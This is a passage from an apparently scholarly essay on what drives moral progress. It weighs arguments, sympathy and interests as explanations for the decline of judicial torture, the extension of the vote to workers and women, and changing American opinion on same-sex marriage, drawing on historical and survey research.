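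In a lecture reported by the Harvard Gazette (2008), Hunt granted that it "might be rather a stretch" to link reading a novel or ordering a portrait to the abolition of torture. Her claim is easier to believe for the 1770s and 1780s, when the novels had been circulating for decades and even defenders of torture felt they had to say they disliked cruelty. It cannot explain the Prussian ban of 1740, let alone the decline of torture in seventeenth-century Munich.

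The historian David Bell, reviewing Hunt's book in the London Review of Books, asks why novels should get so much of the credit. Actors and painters of the same decades also began to present scenes as if nobody were watching, which invited the same kind of identification. As a boy, Rousseau imagined he was Pericles or Cato, not a girl in a novel. Bell also thinks Hunt neglects religion. Educated Europeans had long seen human beings as wretched sinners, and he doubts they could have found universal rights obvious until that view weakened.

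His best objection is that people who had not read novels defended the Revolution against aristocrats who had. These defenders included peasants and artisans in the National Guard at Toulouse. In 1790 a speaker there told the Guardsmen, in the local dialect, that absolutely everyone had an equal right to justice. The objection is weaker against Hunt's account of torture than against her account of rights, because educated people drafted the bans.

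Samuel Moyn, another historian, argues in The Nation that compassion for suffering bodies is older than the novel and probably goes back to medieval devotion to the suffering Jesus. Judicial torture also took hold in medieval Europe, so if Moyn is right, compassion coexisted with it for centuries. He adds that pity can lead to cruelty. During the French Revolution, petitioners from the Paris Commune urged the national legislature to be inhuman "out of pity" and love of humanity.

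### Experiments on reading and empathy

Psychologists have tested how fiction affects modern readers, though nobody can test the original readers of *Clarissa*. *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, by David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano (2013), reported that people assigned to read short literary passages were better at guessing emotions from photographs of eyes than people who had read popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues tried to repeat the finding in 2016 with nearly 800 participants and found no such advantage. Colin Camerer and colleagues also failed to reproduce it in 2018, when they reran 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. A 2018 meta-analysis of 14 studies by David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir found that reading fiction slightly improved performance on such tests, by about 0.15 standard deviations.

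Even a large effect would have given Hunt's argument little support, because recognizing that someone is afraid is different from being troubled by it, and a skilled torturer needs to recognize fear too. But the failed replications don't refute her either, because reading a few pages in a laboratory is a poor substitute for spending weeks with *Clarissa*.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations differ about where torture should have declined first and what else should have changed.

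| Explanation | Where torture should have declined first | What else should have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Where judges or rulers had read the critics | Other practices open to the same objections |
| Sympathy | Where judges or rulers had read the novels, or shared the new view of the body | Cruel punishments, even in countries without judicial torture |
| Alternatives | Where judges could impose lesser punishments without full proof | Little outside the law of proof |

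Hunt's best evidence is in the last column. England had no regular system of judicial torture to abolish, because its juries could convict on circumstantial evidence. Yet in 1783 the English government ended the public procession to the gallows at Tyburn and introduced a raised platform that made hangings quicker. France adopted the guillotine in 1792 for similar reasons. Langbein did not intend his theory to explain changes like these, and something like the new sensitivity to pain that Hunt describes probably contributed to them, whether or not it came from novels. It may also have helped end the torture of condemned prisoners in France.

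For torture before the verdict, the evidence favors Langbein. Pihlajamäki compares Sweden proper, which then included Finland, with Livonia, a Baltic possession of Sweden that had professional judges and a legal culture shaped by German law. Court records from Sweden proper show no sign of systematic judicial torture. In Livonia, he found torture cases, mostly from the 1630s and 1640s, after which the number dropped sharply. The same monarchs ruled both, so the difference probably came from the courts and their law of proof. The later drop is less clear evidence for Langbein, because in 1686 the king told the Livonian high court to follow Swedish usage.

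Historians could also match court registers with inventories of judges' libraries. If judges who owned *Julie* ordered torture less often than colleagues in the same court, who had the same punishments available, that would be evidence for Hunt's account, though judges who were already humane may have been more likely to enjoy sentimental novels. If judges changed their practice soon after buying Beccaria's book, the older view that his arguments helped end torture would be more plausible.

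## How the vote was extended to workers and women

People who extend the vote give up some of their own power, whereas European rulers could ban torture without giving up much. In 1830 only a small minority of men in England could vote, and no women could. By 1928 nearly all British adults could. Each extension needed the consent of men who already had power, so the history of the vote is a good test of whether such people are moved by arguments or by their own interests.

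### Arguments from accepted principles

In July 1848 nearly 300 people met at Seneca Falls, New York, to discuss the position of women. According to the National Constitution Center's *Seneca Falls Declaration*, 68 women and 32 men signed the *Declaration of Sentiments*, which the abolitionist Elizabeth Cady Stanton had modeled on the Declaration of Independence. Her text adds "and women" to Jefferson's "all men are created equal" and keeps his claim that governments derive "their just powers from the consent of the governed." It replaces his list of the king's offenses with a list of those committed by "man."

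The demand for women's suffrage at Seneca Falls was an internal critique of American government. Anyone who thought that just government requires consent needed to explain why women had to obey the law when nobody had asked for their consent. Even so, the vote was the only demand at the convention that did not pass unanimously. Frederick Douglass spoke in favor of it.

The philosopher and member of Parliament John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in Britain in May 1867. Parliament was debating which men to add to the electorate, and Mill moved to replace "man" with "person." In his speech, which the Liberal Democrat History Group has republished, he said that excluding women broke an old British maxim that "taxation and representation should be co-extensive." He lost by 196 votes to 73. The maxim mainly supported votes for widows and unmarried women with property, since a married woman's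 property usually belonged to her husband, and it gave no support to men too poor to pay taxes.

Mill, in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), attacked the whole legal subordination of wives and daughters. He argued that modern societies no longer let birth decide what people may do, and that women were the great exception. To the claim that nature had made women unfit for public life, he replied that if women could not do something, no law was needed to stop them. SaskOER's *Gender and Sexualities* stresses another of his replies, that it is "impossible to know" women's true nature until society grants them freedom. An opponent could respond that, by the same reasoning, nobody knew whether women would vote well. Mill would have answered that those who want to restrict people's freedom must justify it, a principle his liberal readers already accepted in other matters.

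### How opponents answered

Mill's father, the philosopher James Mill, had argued in an encyclopedia article that women did not need the vote because men's interests included theirs. De Champs (2022), in *The interests of women in Bentham's late constitutional thought*, notes that the writers Anna Wheeler and William Thompson strongly opposed this view. James Mill was also inconsistent, since he denied that aristocrats could be trusted with everyone else's interests. The historian Thomas Macaulay pointed this out in 1829, though he wanted to discredit James Mill's reasoning rather than get women the vote.

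Other opponents argued that laws ultimately depend on force, which men supply as soldiers and policemen. In 1889, 104 prominent British women signed an appeal against women's suffrage that relied partly on this argument. To be consistent, they should also have wanted to take the vote from men who were too old or sick to fight. The claim that most women did not want to vote was harder to answer. When Massachusetts let women vote in an advisory referendum on women's suffrage in 1895, only about 23,000 did, a small fraction of those eligible. More than nine in ten voted yes, but opponents had encouraged women to stay away.

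American suffragists also tried the courts. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, made everyone born in the United States a citizen and protected the "privileges or immunities" of citizens. Suffragists argued that voting was one of these privileges. They called this strategy the "New Departure," according to the National Constitution Center's *Minor v. Happersett*. Virginia Minor sued a St. Louis registrar for refusing to register her, and in 1875 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against her.

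According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Minor v. Happersett*, the justices agreed that women were citizens and always had been, but denied that citizenship includes the right to vote. This avoided a contradiction between recognizing women as citizens and letting states deny them the vote. In the Dred Scott case, Taney had instead refused to admit that Black Americans were citizens at all. The court had decent legal grounds for separating citizenship from voting, because children were citizens who could not vote, and nearly every state had excluded women since the founding. The chief justice wrote that the court's job was to decide "what the law is, not to declare what it should be," which Teaching American History's *Minor v. Happersett* describes as choosing precedent over principle. Suffragists then had to persuade legislatures and male voters.

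### Bentham's silence

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham accepted the case for women's votes long before Seneca Falls. In 1789 he drafted a constitution for France that gave the vote to every citizen, "male or female," who was an adult, of sound mind and able to read. He thought each person was the best judge of their own interests. He answered the objection that voting would distract women from their homes by replying that men had domestic duties as well.

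He never published the draft. In 1817, when he publicly called for a wide extension of the vote in Britain, he said it was premature to include women. In an 1823 manuscript, he explained that the prejudice against including them was "too general, and too intense" for a proposal to have any chance. His published constitutional code of 1830 excluded women without giving a reason.

The political theorist Terence Ball doubts that this was only tactics and thinks Bentham considered women inferior. De Champs answers that Bentham's manuscripts defended women's votes on principle for more than thirty years. She also points out that he tried to protect women's interests in other ways, such as by proposing that two of the five people observing the judge be women in lawsuits where men's and women's interests conflicted. Her view fits most of the evidence better, although in 1819 Bentham called it absurd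 to mix the sexes in an elected assembly.

The essay *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* uses Bentham's silence to argue that philosophical and social progress are "totally decoupled." A commenter replies that such examples show only that the two are somewhat decoupled, which seems right. Bentham's conclusion changed no law in his lifetime, but the younger Mill, who wrote in his autobiography that Bentham had been "wholly on our side," knew of it and later took the question to Parliament.

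### Why an elite might give votes away

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote to poorer men to prevent revolution. This explanation does not require any change in moral belief. In their account, elites could not prevent a revolt by offering money while keeping power, because the poor would not believe the payments would continue.

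In a hypothetical country, 80 poor people earn 10 a year each and 20 rich people earn 40. Taxes can take at most half of all income, because people would hide the rest, and the government divides the proceeds equally among everyone. At the maximum rate, each poor person ends up with 13 and each rich person with 28. A revolution would destroy 40 percent of the country's income and give the rest to the poor, who would get 12 each.

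Revolution is possible only in a crisis, and a crisis has just begun. The table adds up each person's income over ten years, starting with this year.

| What happens | Each poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| The poor revolt | 120 | 0 |
| The poor get the vote and choose the top tax rate | 130 | 280 |
| The rich pay taxes only in crises, expected in 1 of every 10 later years | 106 | 377 |
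| The rich pay taxes only in crises, expected in 9 of every 10 later years | 127 | 291 |

If crises are rare, the rich would prefer to pay the poor now and stop when the danger passes. The poor can foresee this and would get more from a revolution, so the rich have to give them the vote. If crises are frequent, the poor can count on future payments, so the rich can keep their power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state long before it became a democracy. They later corrected the proposition that states when each outcome occurs, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes, but the rich still have difficulty making a believable promise.

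Their evidence comes from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, where unrest came shortly before the main reforms and redistribution generally increased afterward. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. They reject the idea that Enlightenment values persuaded the elite, because the works of Rousseau and Thomas Paine had circulated across Europe for decades before most of the reforms. But unrest was so common in the nineteenth century that historians could find some before almost any reform. The link to equality is also weaker than it first appeared. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later found, in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, that democracy does not uniformly reduce inequality.

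Some of the British evidence is doubtful too. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the Reform Act of 1832, as saying that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, shows that this quotation combines remarks from two occasions and gets some words wrong. He argues that Grey used "revolution" to mean a drastic change in the electoral system, such as universal suffrage, rather than an uprising. But Grey also warned against "sudden change and violent disturbance" in the same passage, so he may have meant both.

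The 1832 act also fits the model poorly. It gave the vote to better-off householders and left out nearly all workers. In the model, an extension that leaves the poor a minority of voters is useless as a promise to them. Fielding, in *The 'Great' Reform Act of 1832*, says that the act's purpose was to give middle-class men the vote so that it need not be given to working-class men. Radicals noticed this at the time. In November 1831 the newspaper *Poor Man's Guardian* compared the government to a rich man who owes a sovereign to each of twenty people, pays the five strongest in full, asks them to keep the others away, and gives the other fifteen nothing.

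The model fits the Second Reform Act of 1867 better, since the act followed riots in London's Hyde Park and made workers a majority of voters in the towns. A rival explanation is that the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli hoped to win the new voters' support. Acemoglu and Robinson object that his party lost the next election, but he could still have expected to win when he backed the act.

### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

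Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used local data to test the theory that fear of revolution helped reform. From August 1830, farm laborers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines, often after sending threats signed by a mythical Captain Swing. Britain's election the following spring was effectively a referendum on Grey's reform bill. If the theory was right, the reformers should have gained most where voters had seen riots nearby.

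Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared constituencies with similar voting histories, economies and electoral rules. Each additional riot went with a rise of about 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats that reformers won. Riots were probably not just more common where reformers were already popular, because the number of nearby riots had no clear relationship with the results of the 1830 election, held before most of the riots.

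Reformers won 43 percent of the seats in the average constituency in 1830 and 57 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of this increase on their most cautious estimate. From their own figures, the share appears to be about a third, since the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which would account for 4.5 points out of nearly 14. Another of their methods uses the fact that the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so places farther away had fewer. It gives an effect about five times as large, or 24 points in the average constituency. If that were right, reformers would have lost ground without the riots, which is hard to believe when reform was so popular.

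The study is good evidence that the riots helped elect reformers, but it cannot show why people voted as they did. Some may have pitied hungry laborers or blamed the old system for their misery. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* finds that peaceful agitation and mass support also mattered in the first major Commons vote on the bill, which survived by 302 to 301 in March 1831. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* offers a different account, in which Grey's party, the Whigs, mainly wanted to constrain the executive.

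The riots helped to pass the bill, but other people had designed it. Whig leaders had long wanted to give votes to property owners and seats to the growing industrial cities, partly from principle and partly because they expected the new voters to support them. The laborers were not demanding the vote in any organized way, and they did not get it. This process differs from the one in Anderson's theory, in which contention makes the powerful respond to the people they have wronged.

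### Why men gave wives property rights

Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changed social values, and do not claim that fear of revolution explains it. They reason that women's votes would not redistribute much from rich to poor. That is open to question, since the economists John Lott and Lawrence Kenny found in 1999 that American states spent more after women began to vote. But women were unlikely to seize property by force, so any explanation based on men's interests must rest on something other than fear of revolution.

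In *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?* (2009), Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt try to explain why all-male legislatures gave wives economic rights decades before women could vote. Under English common law, a wife's earnings belonged to her husband. Acts of 1870 and 1882 let wives keep their earnings and own property separately, and many American states made similar changes.

In their model, every man would like his own wife to have no rights. But he has reasons to want other men's wives to have them:

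- He cares about his daughters, who will be other men's wives.
- Mothers in the model care more than fathers about their children's welfare, so they spend more on education when they have more say.
- His children will marry other people's children, and he wants them to marry educated people.

A law has to treat all wives alike, so a husband must weigh the law's benefits against his loss of power at home. Suppose that loss is worth 5 to him. When most jobs require little schooling, the benefits might be worth 3, and he opposes the law. Once industry begins to reward education, the benefits might rise to 7, and he supports it.

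Doepke and Tertilt compare this prediction with the history of England and the United States, where the new laws came at about the time that schooling expanded and families became smaller. The timing fits the prediction, but many other things changed in the same decades, including the size of the women's movement. The comparison also cannot show that legislators reasoned this way. The theory is only partly about self-interest, because a father who votes for a law out of fear of what a son-in-law might do to his daughter is acting from sympathy with her, even if an economist counts her welfare as one of his interests.

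### Party competition and women's votes

The political scientist Dawn Teele argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians gave women the vote when they faced strong competition and expected to gain from women's support. A large and broadly based suffrage movement made this more likely, because it could pressure politicians and offer to mobilize the new voters. Teele used archives and voting records from Britain, France and the United States. Her statistical comparison of American states found that those with more competitive politics and stronger movements were more likely to give women the vote, which helps explain why western states did so first.

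Her most striking case is France, where Condorcet published an argument for women's political rights in 1790 but women did not get the vote until 1944. In between, the lower house approved women's suffrage several times, but the Senate blocked it. The Radicals, an anticlerical party that was powerful in the Senate, feared that women would vote as their priests told them. British Liberals similarly worried that a bill limited to women with property would mostly add Conservative voters. In 1912 the largest British suffrage organization responded by supporting Labour candidates, which gave the Liberals more to lose by delaying.

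Teele's evidence makes it hard to believe that good arguments were enough to win the vote. The movements' contribution is less clear, because activists may find it easier to organize where people already agree with them. Historians also often have to infer how politicians expected women to vote, since politicians had reason to present electoral calculations as matters of principle.

### Timing and content

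Interests largely decided when people got the vote. Bentham and Condorcet had stated the main case for women's votes by 1790, but Britain, the United States and France acted on it only between 1918 and 1944, and the order had little to do with which country had heard it first. Chance also mattered. In 1893, after nearly 32,000 people had signed a petition, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote. The bill passed the upper house by two votes because two opponents switched sides to embarrass the premier, who had been trying to defeat it by underhanded means.

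Political interests also affected how far the vote was extended. British radicals demanded votes for all men, but the Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to only some of them. British suffragists demanded the vote on the same terms as men. In 1918 Parliament gave it only to women over 30 who met a property qualification, partly so that women would not outnumber men at the polls. Women got the vote on equal terms in 1928.

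Interests also changed how suffragists argued for the vote. The historian Aileen Kraditor found that after about 1890, American suffragists relied less on equal rights and more on what women's votes could achieve. Some white suffragists argued that their votes would help preserve white supremacy in the South. This argument may have appealed to legislators who would never have accepted Stanton's argument, but it abandoned the principle of equality she had taken from Jefferson.

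Still, politicians could hope to win women's votes by granting suffrage only because many women wanted it, and the appeal to equal rights had helped persuade those women. The same appeal gave some men a reason to support suffrage even when they had nothing to gain. Several American states put the question to a referendum of male voters, who, unlike politicians, could not expect women to reward them with office. New York's male voters rejected women's suffrage in 1915 and approved it in 1917. Between the two votes, suffragists canvassed the state again, the United States entered the First World War, and Tammany Hall, New York City's Democratic machine, stopped opposing the suffragists.

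## What decades of opinion surveys show

New York's two referendums on women's suffrage recorded how men voted, but not whether any particular man changed his mind, which surveys can sometimes show. The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked American adults many of the same moral questions since 1972. Researchers have used it to test whether arguments move public opinion and to measure how much opinion changes only because older people die.

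### The moral argument theory

In 2015 Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling, two Swedish researchers, proposed a theory of why American opinion on moral issues tends to become more liberal. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, list its four assumptions:

1. People regularly hear arguments about moral issues, in conversation or in the media.
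2. Liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty. Arguments about purity, loyalty, authority or government overreach matter mainly to conservatives.
3. People agree about which kinds of argument support which opinion, even when they disagree about the opinion itself.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument they accept.

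If all four are true, an opinion with more of the widely accepted arguments on its side can win converts from everyone, while the opposite opinion wins them mainly from conservatives. The first opinion should therefore spread among liberals and then among conservatives. In this account, internal critique works slowly and on average, because the winning arguments appeal to values that nearly everyone already holds, and nobody has to notice a contradiction in their own beliefs.

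Researchers measure an opinion's "argument advantage" by giving participants a list of general reasons, such as "someone is denied his or her rights," and asking which ones could justify each side of an issue. The advantage of "yes" is the share of the four widely accepted kinds of argument that a participant ticks for "yes," minus the share ticked for "no." If a participant thinks that fairness and harm support "yes" and that liberty supports "no," the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers average these scores over all participants. The average could be anywhere from −1 to 1, but on 27 issues from a national election survey it ranged from −0.24 to 0.28.

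The third assumption has good support. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) found that men and women, young and old, and liberals and conservatives matched arguments to opinions in much the same way. So did people in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil.

### How well the theory predicts

In 2019 Strimling, Eriksson and two colleagues compared argument advantage with 44 years of American polling on 74 issues. Opinions with an advantage had generally become more popular, and those with a larger advantage had gained faster. Stockholm University attributes the rapid change on gay rights to the fact that supporters of same-sex marriage argue from fairness, while opponents argue from authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moves more slowly because both sides have strong arguments.

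The participants in that study rated the arguments after most of the change had happened, so knowing which side was winning might have influenced their ratings. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) therefore published forecasts, in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, before the next GSS results came out. The pandemic delayed that survey, and its response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent. On the 60 questions they could check, their forecasts were typically off by about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for a forecast of no change. The forecasts got the direction of change right 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Extending past trends gave equally small errors overall.

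The forecasts did poorly on questions connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol, such as whether to allow speech in favor of military rule. Without 14 such questions, the forecasts got the direction right 76 percent of the time and beat the trends. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence. On questions about homosexuality, the typical error was about 1.9 points, half the error of a forecast of no change.

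Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether liberals who often discuss politics had moved further toward the advantaged opinion. These liberals were more likely to hold it, especially on issues where the advantage was large, but the effect was small. If 70 percent of liberals held an opinion, the model would predict about 72.5 percent among liberals who discussed politics one standard deviation more often.

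A rival explanation is that discussion makes people more typical of their own side. Eriksson and colleagues reject it because discussion had little systematic effect on conservatives. But in the larger of their two surveys, conservatives who talked more were slightly less likely to hold the advantaged opinion, as the rival explanation predicts. This result is also consistent with their own theory if talkative conservatives mostly talk to one another, so the study does not clearly favor either explanation.

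Experiments can test the fourth assumption. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 375 Americans for their views on nine issues and then gave them short arguments to read. Arguments from care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from loyalty, authority and tradition moved only conservatives. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, participants' values were a better predictor of which arguments worked than their political affiliation was. This experiment is the most direct evidence that arguments of the right kind can change people's answers, though the changes may not last.

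### What a successful forecast proves

Strimling and colleagues think their forecasts show that arguments drive the change. A forecast does rule out the possibility that someone chose the explanation to fit a known result. But a third factor, such as growing prosperity or declining religion, could move opinion toward the positions that liberty and harm arguments favor, even if the arguments persuaded nobody.

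Argument advantage may also partly measure sympathy. Someone who ticks "someone is cruel" as a reason against a policy may be reporting sympathy for its victims. And because the forecasts concern national totals, they don't provide the evidence Rehren and Blunden demand, that the people who reasoned were also the ones who changed.

### Separating persuasion from cohort replacement

National totals also reflect cohort replacement. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) estimates its contribution with a standard method taken from the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, which uses surveys of different people in different years. Suppose support for some policy rises by 28 points in twenty years.

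1. The researcher estimates how much support changes each year among people with the same year of birth. If it rises by 1 point a year, changed minds account for 20 points.
2. She estimates how much more supportive people are for each year later they were born. Suppose the difference is half a point.
3. She compares the average year of birth in the first and last surveys. If it is 16 years later in the last one, replacement accounts for the other 8 points, or 29 percent of the change.

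The 20 points are a net figure. They could mean that 20 percent of people converted, or that 30 percent converted and 10 percent changed in the opposite direction. Researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly to see who changed their minds.

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used General Social Survey interviews from 2006 to 2014 that asked people the same questions three times, two years apart. Someone who gives a new answer in the second interview because she has changed her mind should usually repeat it in the third, while someone who was only wavering is about as likely to go back to her first answer as to repeat the new one.

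One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been wavering, about 129 would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people showed a lasting change. On their own assumptions the figure should be about 37, because those 37 and half of the other 220 would add up to the 147 who gave the new answer again. Even 37 people is less than 2 percent of the sample.

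They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of their 183 measures, and little on most of the others. Their method would miss a change that moved everyone's answers by the same amount. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied another method to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that most people's views are settled before adulthood.

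Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, challenged this conclusion using surveys that followed people for up to 36 years. He found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but people's answers changed by only about 0.07 standard deviations per decade on average. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that the two sides' findings are fairly similar. Across 609 questions in five countries, they found that lasting changes during the surveys accounted on average for less than a tenth of the stable differences between people.

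Even if only 1 percent of adults permanently changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would shift by 20 points in forty years. The interviews are therefore consistent with the moral argument theory, which predicts slow trends, but they make it unlikely that arguments often convert large numbers of adults at once. Arguments may have more effect on people who are still forming their views, but a survey that begins at age 18 cannot show whether a teenager was persuaded or copied her friends.

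### Gay rights as the exception

Gay rights are the clearest exception to this stability. All six of Kiley and Vaisey's questions on the subject showed lasting change. Support for legalizing marijuana also rose quickly in those years, but mostly because younger generations replaced older ones. Liberty is an obvious argument for both causes, so something else must have led more adults to reconsider same-sex marriage. Kiley and Vaisey suggest it was the intense public attention to the issue.

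In 1988, 11.6 percent of Americans agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry. By 2016, 59.2 percent did. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared hundreds of survey questions and found that no other American attitude had changed as much or as fast. Support for letting a poor woman have an abortion if she cannot afford more children fell slightly, from 48.9 percent in 1972 to 43.9 percent in 2016.

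Most of the change in opinion on same-sex marriage came from people changing their minds rather than from younger generations replacing older ones. In studies that ended in 2010, the sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed only about a third of the change to generational replacement. If that share held until 2016, people changing their minds accounted for about 32 points of the 48-point change. Polls also show support rising within generations. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* reports that between 2003 and 2013 support rose from 17 to 31 percent among Americans born from 1928 to 1945, and from 51 to 70 percent among those born after 1980.

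Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, report that year of birth alone captures about 67 percent of what their fuller model explains about American views on whether homosexuality is justifiable. This is compatible with Baunach's estimate, though it seems to show the opposite. The 67 percent is a share of the differences between people, including differences between generations that existed from the start, not the share of the change that came from replacement.

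The best evidence from repeated interviews comes from New Zealand. *Sexual prejudice declined across generational cohorts and genders* (Clarke, Sibley and Osborne, 2026) analyzed annual answers from 63,558 people between 2014 and 2024. Older people began with more prejudice, but it fell at similar rates in most generations, though the researchers had expected the rates to differ.

### Arguments, contact and a presidential campaign

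The timing of the change in American opinion is hard to reconcile with the theory that moral argument drove it. Keleher and Smith report that from 1973 to 1991, between 70 and 78 percent of Americans said sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong. By 2004 the figure had fallen to 57 percent. If arguments from fairness and harm were equally persuasive throughout, they should have had a visible effect in those first eighteen years. The AIDS epidemic may have counteracted them in the 1980s, but it does not explain why they had no visible effect in the 1970s.

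People may not have thought at first that the fairness argument applied. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe how the public debate moved from religion and morality toward civil rights and equality. Researchers measured argument advantage only after that shift, so participants in 2018 may have seen fairness as relevant when people in 1975 thought only about decency. If so, activists helped create the advantage that, according to the theory, explains their success.

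Personal contact probably helped too. Rosenfeld finds that the share of Americans who knew they had a gay friend or relative rose sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, and that people with gay friends were more supportive of gay rights. But gay people may choose to come out to friends who already seem tolerant. Daniel DellaPosta's *Gay Acquaintanceship and Attitudes Toward Homosexuality* (2018) partly addresses this problem by following the same people over time. Those who knew a gay person in 2006 became more supportive of same-sex marriage over the next few years than those who did not. Canvassing experiments, which assign conversations at random, are a better test of whether a conversation changes minds.

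People also cite contact when explaining why their views changed. In Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013), 14 percent of Americans said they had changed their minds and now supported same-sex marriage. About a third of them said this was because they knew someone gay, and a quarter mentioned getting older, becoming more open or thinking about the issue more. People are not very reliable judges of why they changed their minds, and knowing a gay couple may make an argument about fairness convincing.

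Rosenfeld also credits Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. Until then, he says, national leaders who mentioned gay people had been hostile. Clinton promised to support gay rights, and opinion began to liberalize that year in every generation. As president, Clinton signed laws that kept gay soldiers in the closet and denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, but opinion kept liberalizing. The timing suggests that his campaign may have influenced opinion, though many gay people were also coming out then. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, observe that scholars know a great deal about who supports same-sex marriage but have little evidence about what changed people's views.

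### Hooker's study and the psychiatrists' vote

New facts had a clearer effect on psychiatrists than on the public. In the 1950s American psychiatry classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, largely on the evidence of patients who had come for treatment. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker studied gay men who were not patients, after a gay former student urged her to. In a 1957 paper, she compared 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men of similar age, intelligence and education. Each man took three personality tests, including the Rorschach inkblot test. Experts who did not know which men were gay could not reliably pick them out from the results, and they rated about two-thirds of each group as average or better in adjustment.

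Hooker's sample was small and she left out men in therapy, so she could not show that gay men in general were as healthy as other men. But many psychiatrists believed that homosexuality was itself a symptom of illness, and even a few well-adjusted gay men were evidence against that.

The official diagnosis remained in place for sixteen years after her study. In 1970, gay activists disrupted the annual meeting of the American Psychiatric Association in San Francisco. At the next meeting, in 1971, Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the government had fired for being gay, seized the microphone. In 1972, John Fryer, a psychiatrist, wore a mask as he told his colleagues that he was gay.

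Robert Spitzer, a member of the association's committee on diagnoses, met some of the protesters and arranged a debate. He then proposed that a condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or impairs a person's ability to function socially. Many gay people met neither condition. He argued that if psychiatrists called homosexuality a disorder merely because they thought it less than ideal, they would also have to list celibacy, racism and vegetarianism. The association's board removed the diagnosis in December 1973. Opponents forced a referendum of the members, and 58 percent of those who voted upheld the decision.

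This is one of the better examples of protest and internal critique working together. Hooker's evidence had been available since 1957, but it took protest to get the association to reconsider the diagnosis. Spitzer's consistency argument then gave psychiatrists a reason to change it that did not depend on liking the protesters. Politics affected when the association acted, but the evidence for the old diagnosis was weak regardless of what prompted the review. Some critics still take the referendum as proof that politics decided a scientific question.

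The decision had no visible effect on public opinion for almost two decades. It may have helped indirectly, by taking a medical argument away from opponents of gay rights and making it less risky to come out.

### The decline since 2022

Support for same-sex marriage has recently stopped rising. Gallup recorded 71 percent in 2022 and 2023, 69 percent in 2024 and 68 percent in May 2025. This 3-point drop could be sampling error, but support among Republicans fell every year, from 55 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025. The share of all Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 percent in 2022 to 64 percent in 2023 and was still 64 percent in 2025.

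Some of the decline in Republican support for gay marriage may reflect a change in who calls themselves a Republican. Party membership was among the things Kiley and Vaisey's respondents changed most lastingly, so supporters may have left the party without changing their views on marriage. Party switching cannot explain the lower national figures, since people who switch are still counted in them.

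The moral argument theory predicts that conservatives will follow liberals, not reverse course. Its defenders can say that political events, such as the bitter dispute over transgender rights, have temporarily outweighed the arguments. But they do not say how long such an interruption can last, so it is difficult to tell when a reversal counts against the theory. Strimling and colleagues did publish forecasts up to 2030. If acceptance of gay relationships is still below its 2022 level by then, it will be hard to call the decline a brief interruption.

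## Experiments on arguments, hypocrisy and sympathy

Surveys can show that opinion changed, but too much else happens in any decade to tell why. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who hears an argument, so if those people later differ from the ones who didn't hear it, the argument is probably the cause. But the effects are usually small, and most participants are students or people paid to answer questions online.

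### Rokeach's students

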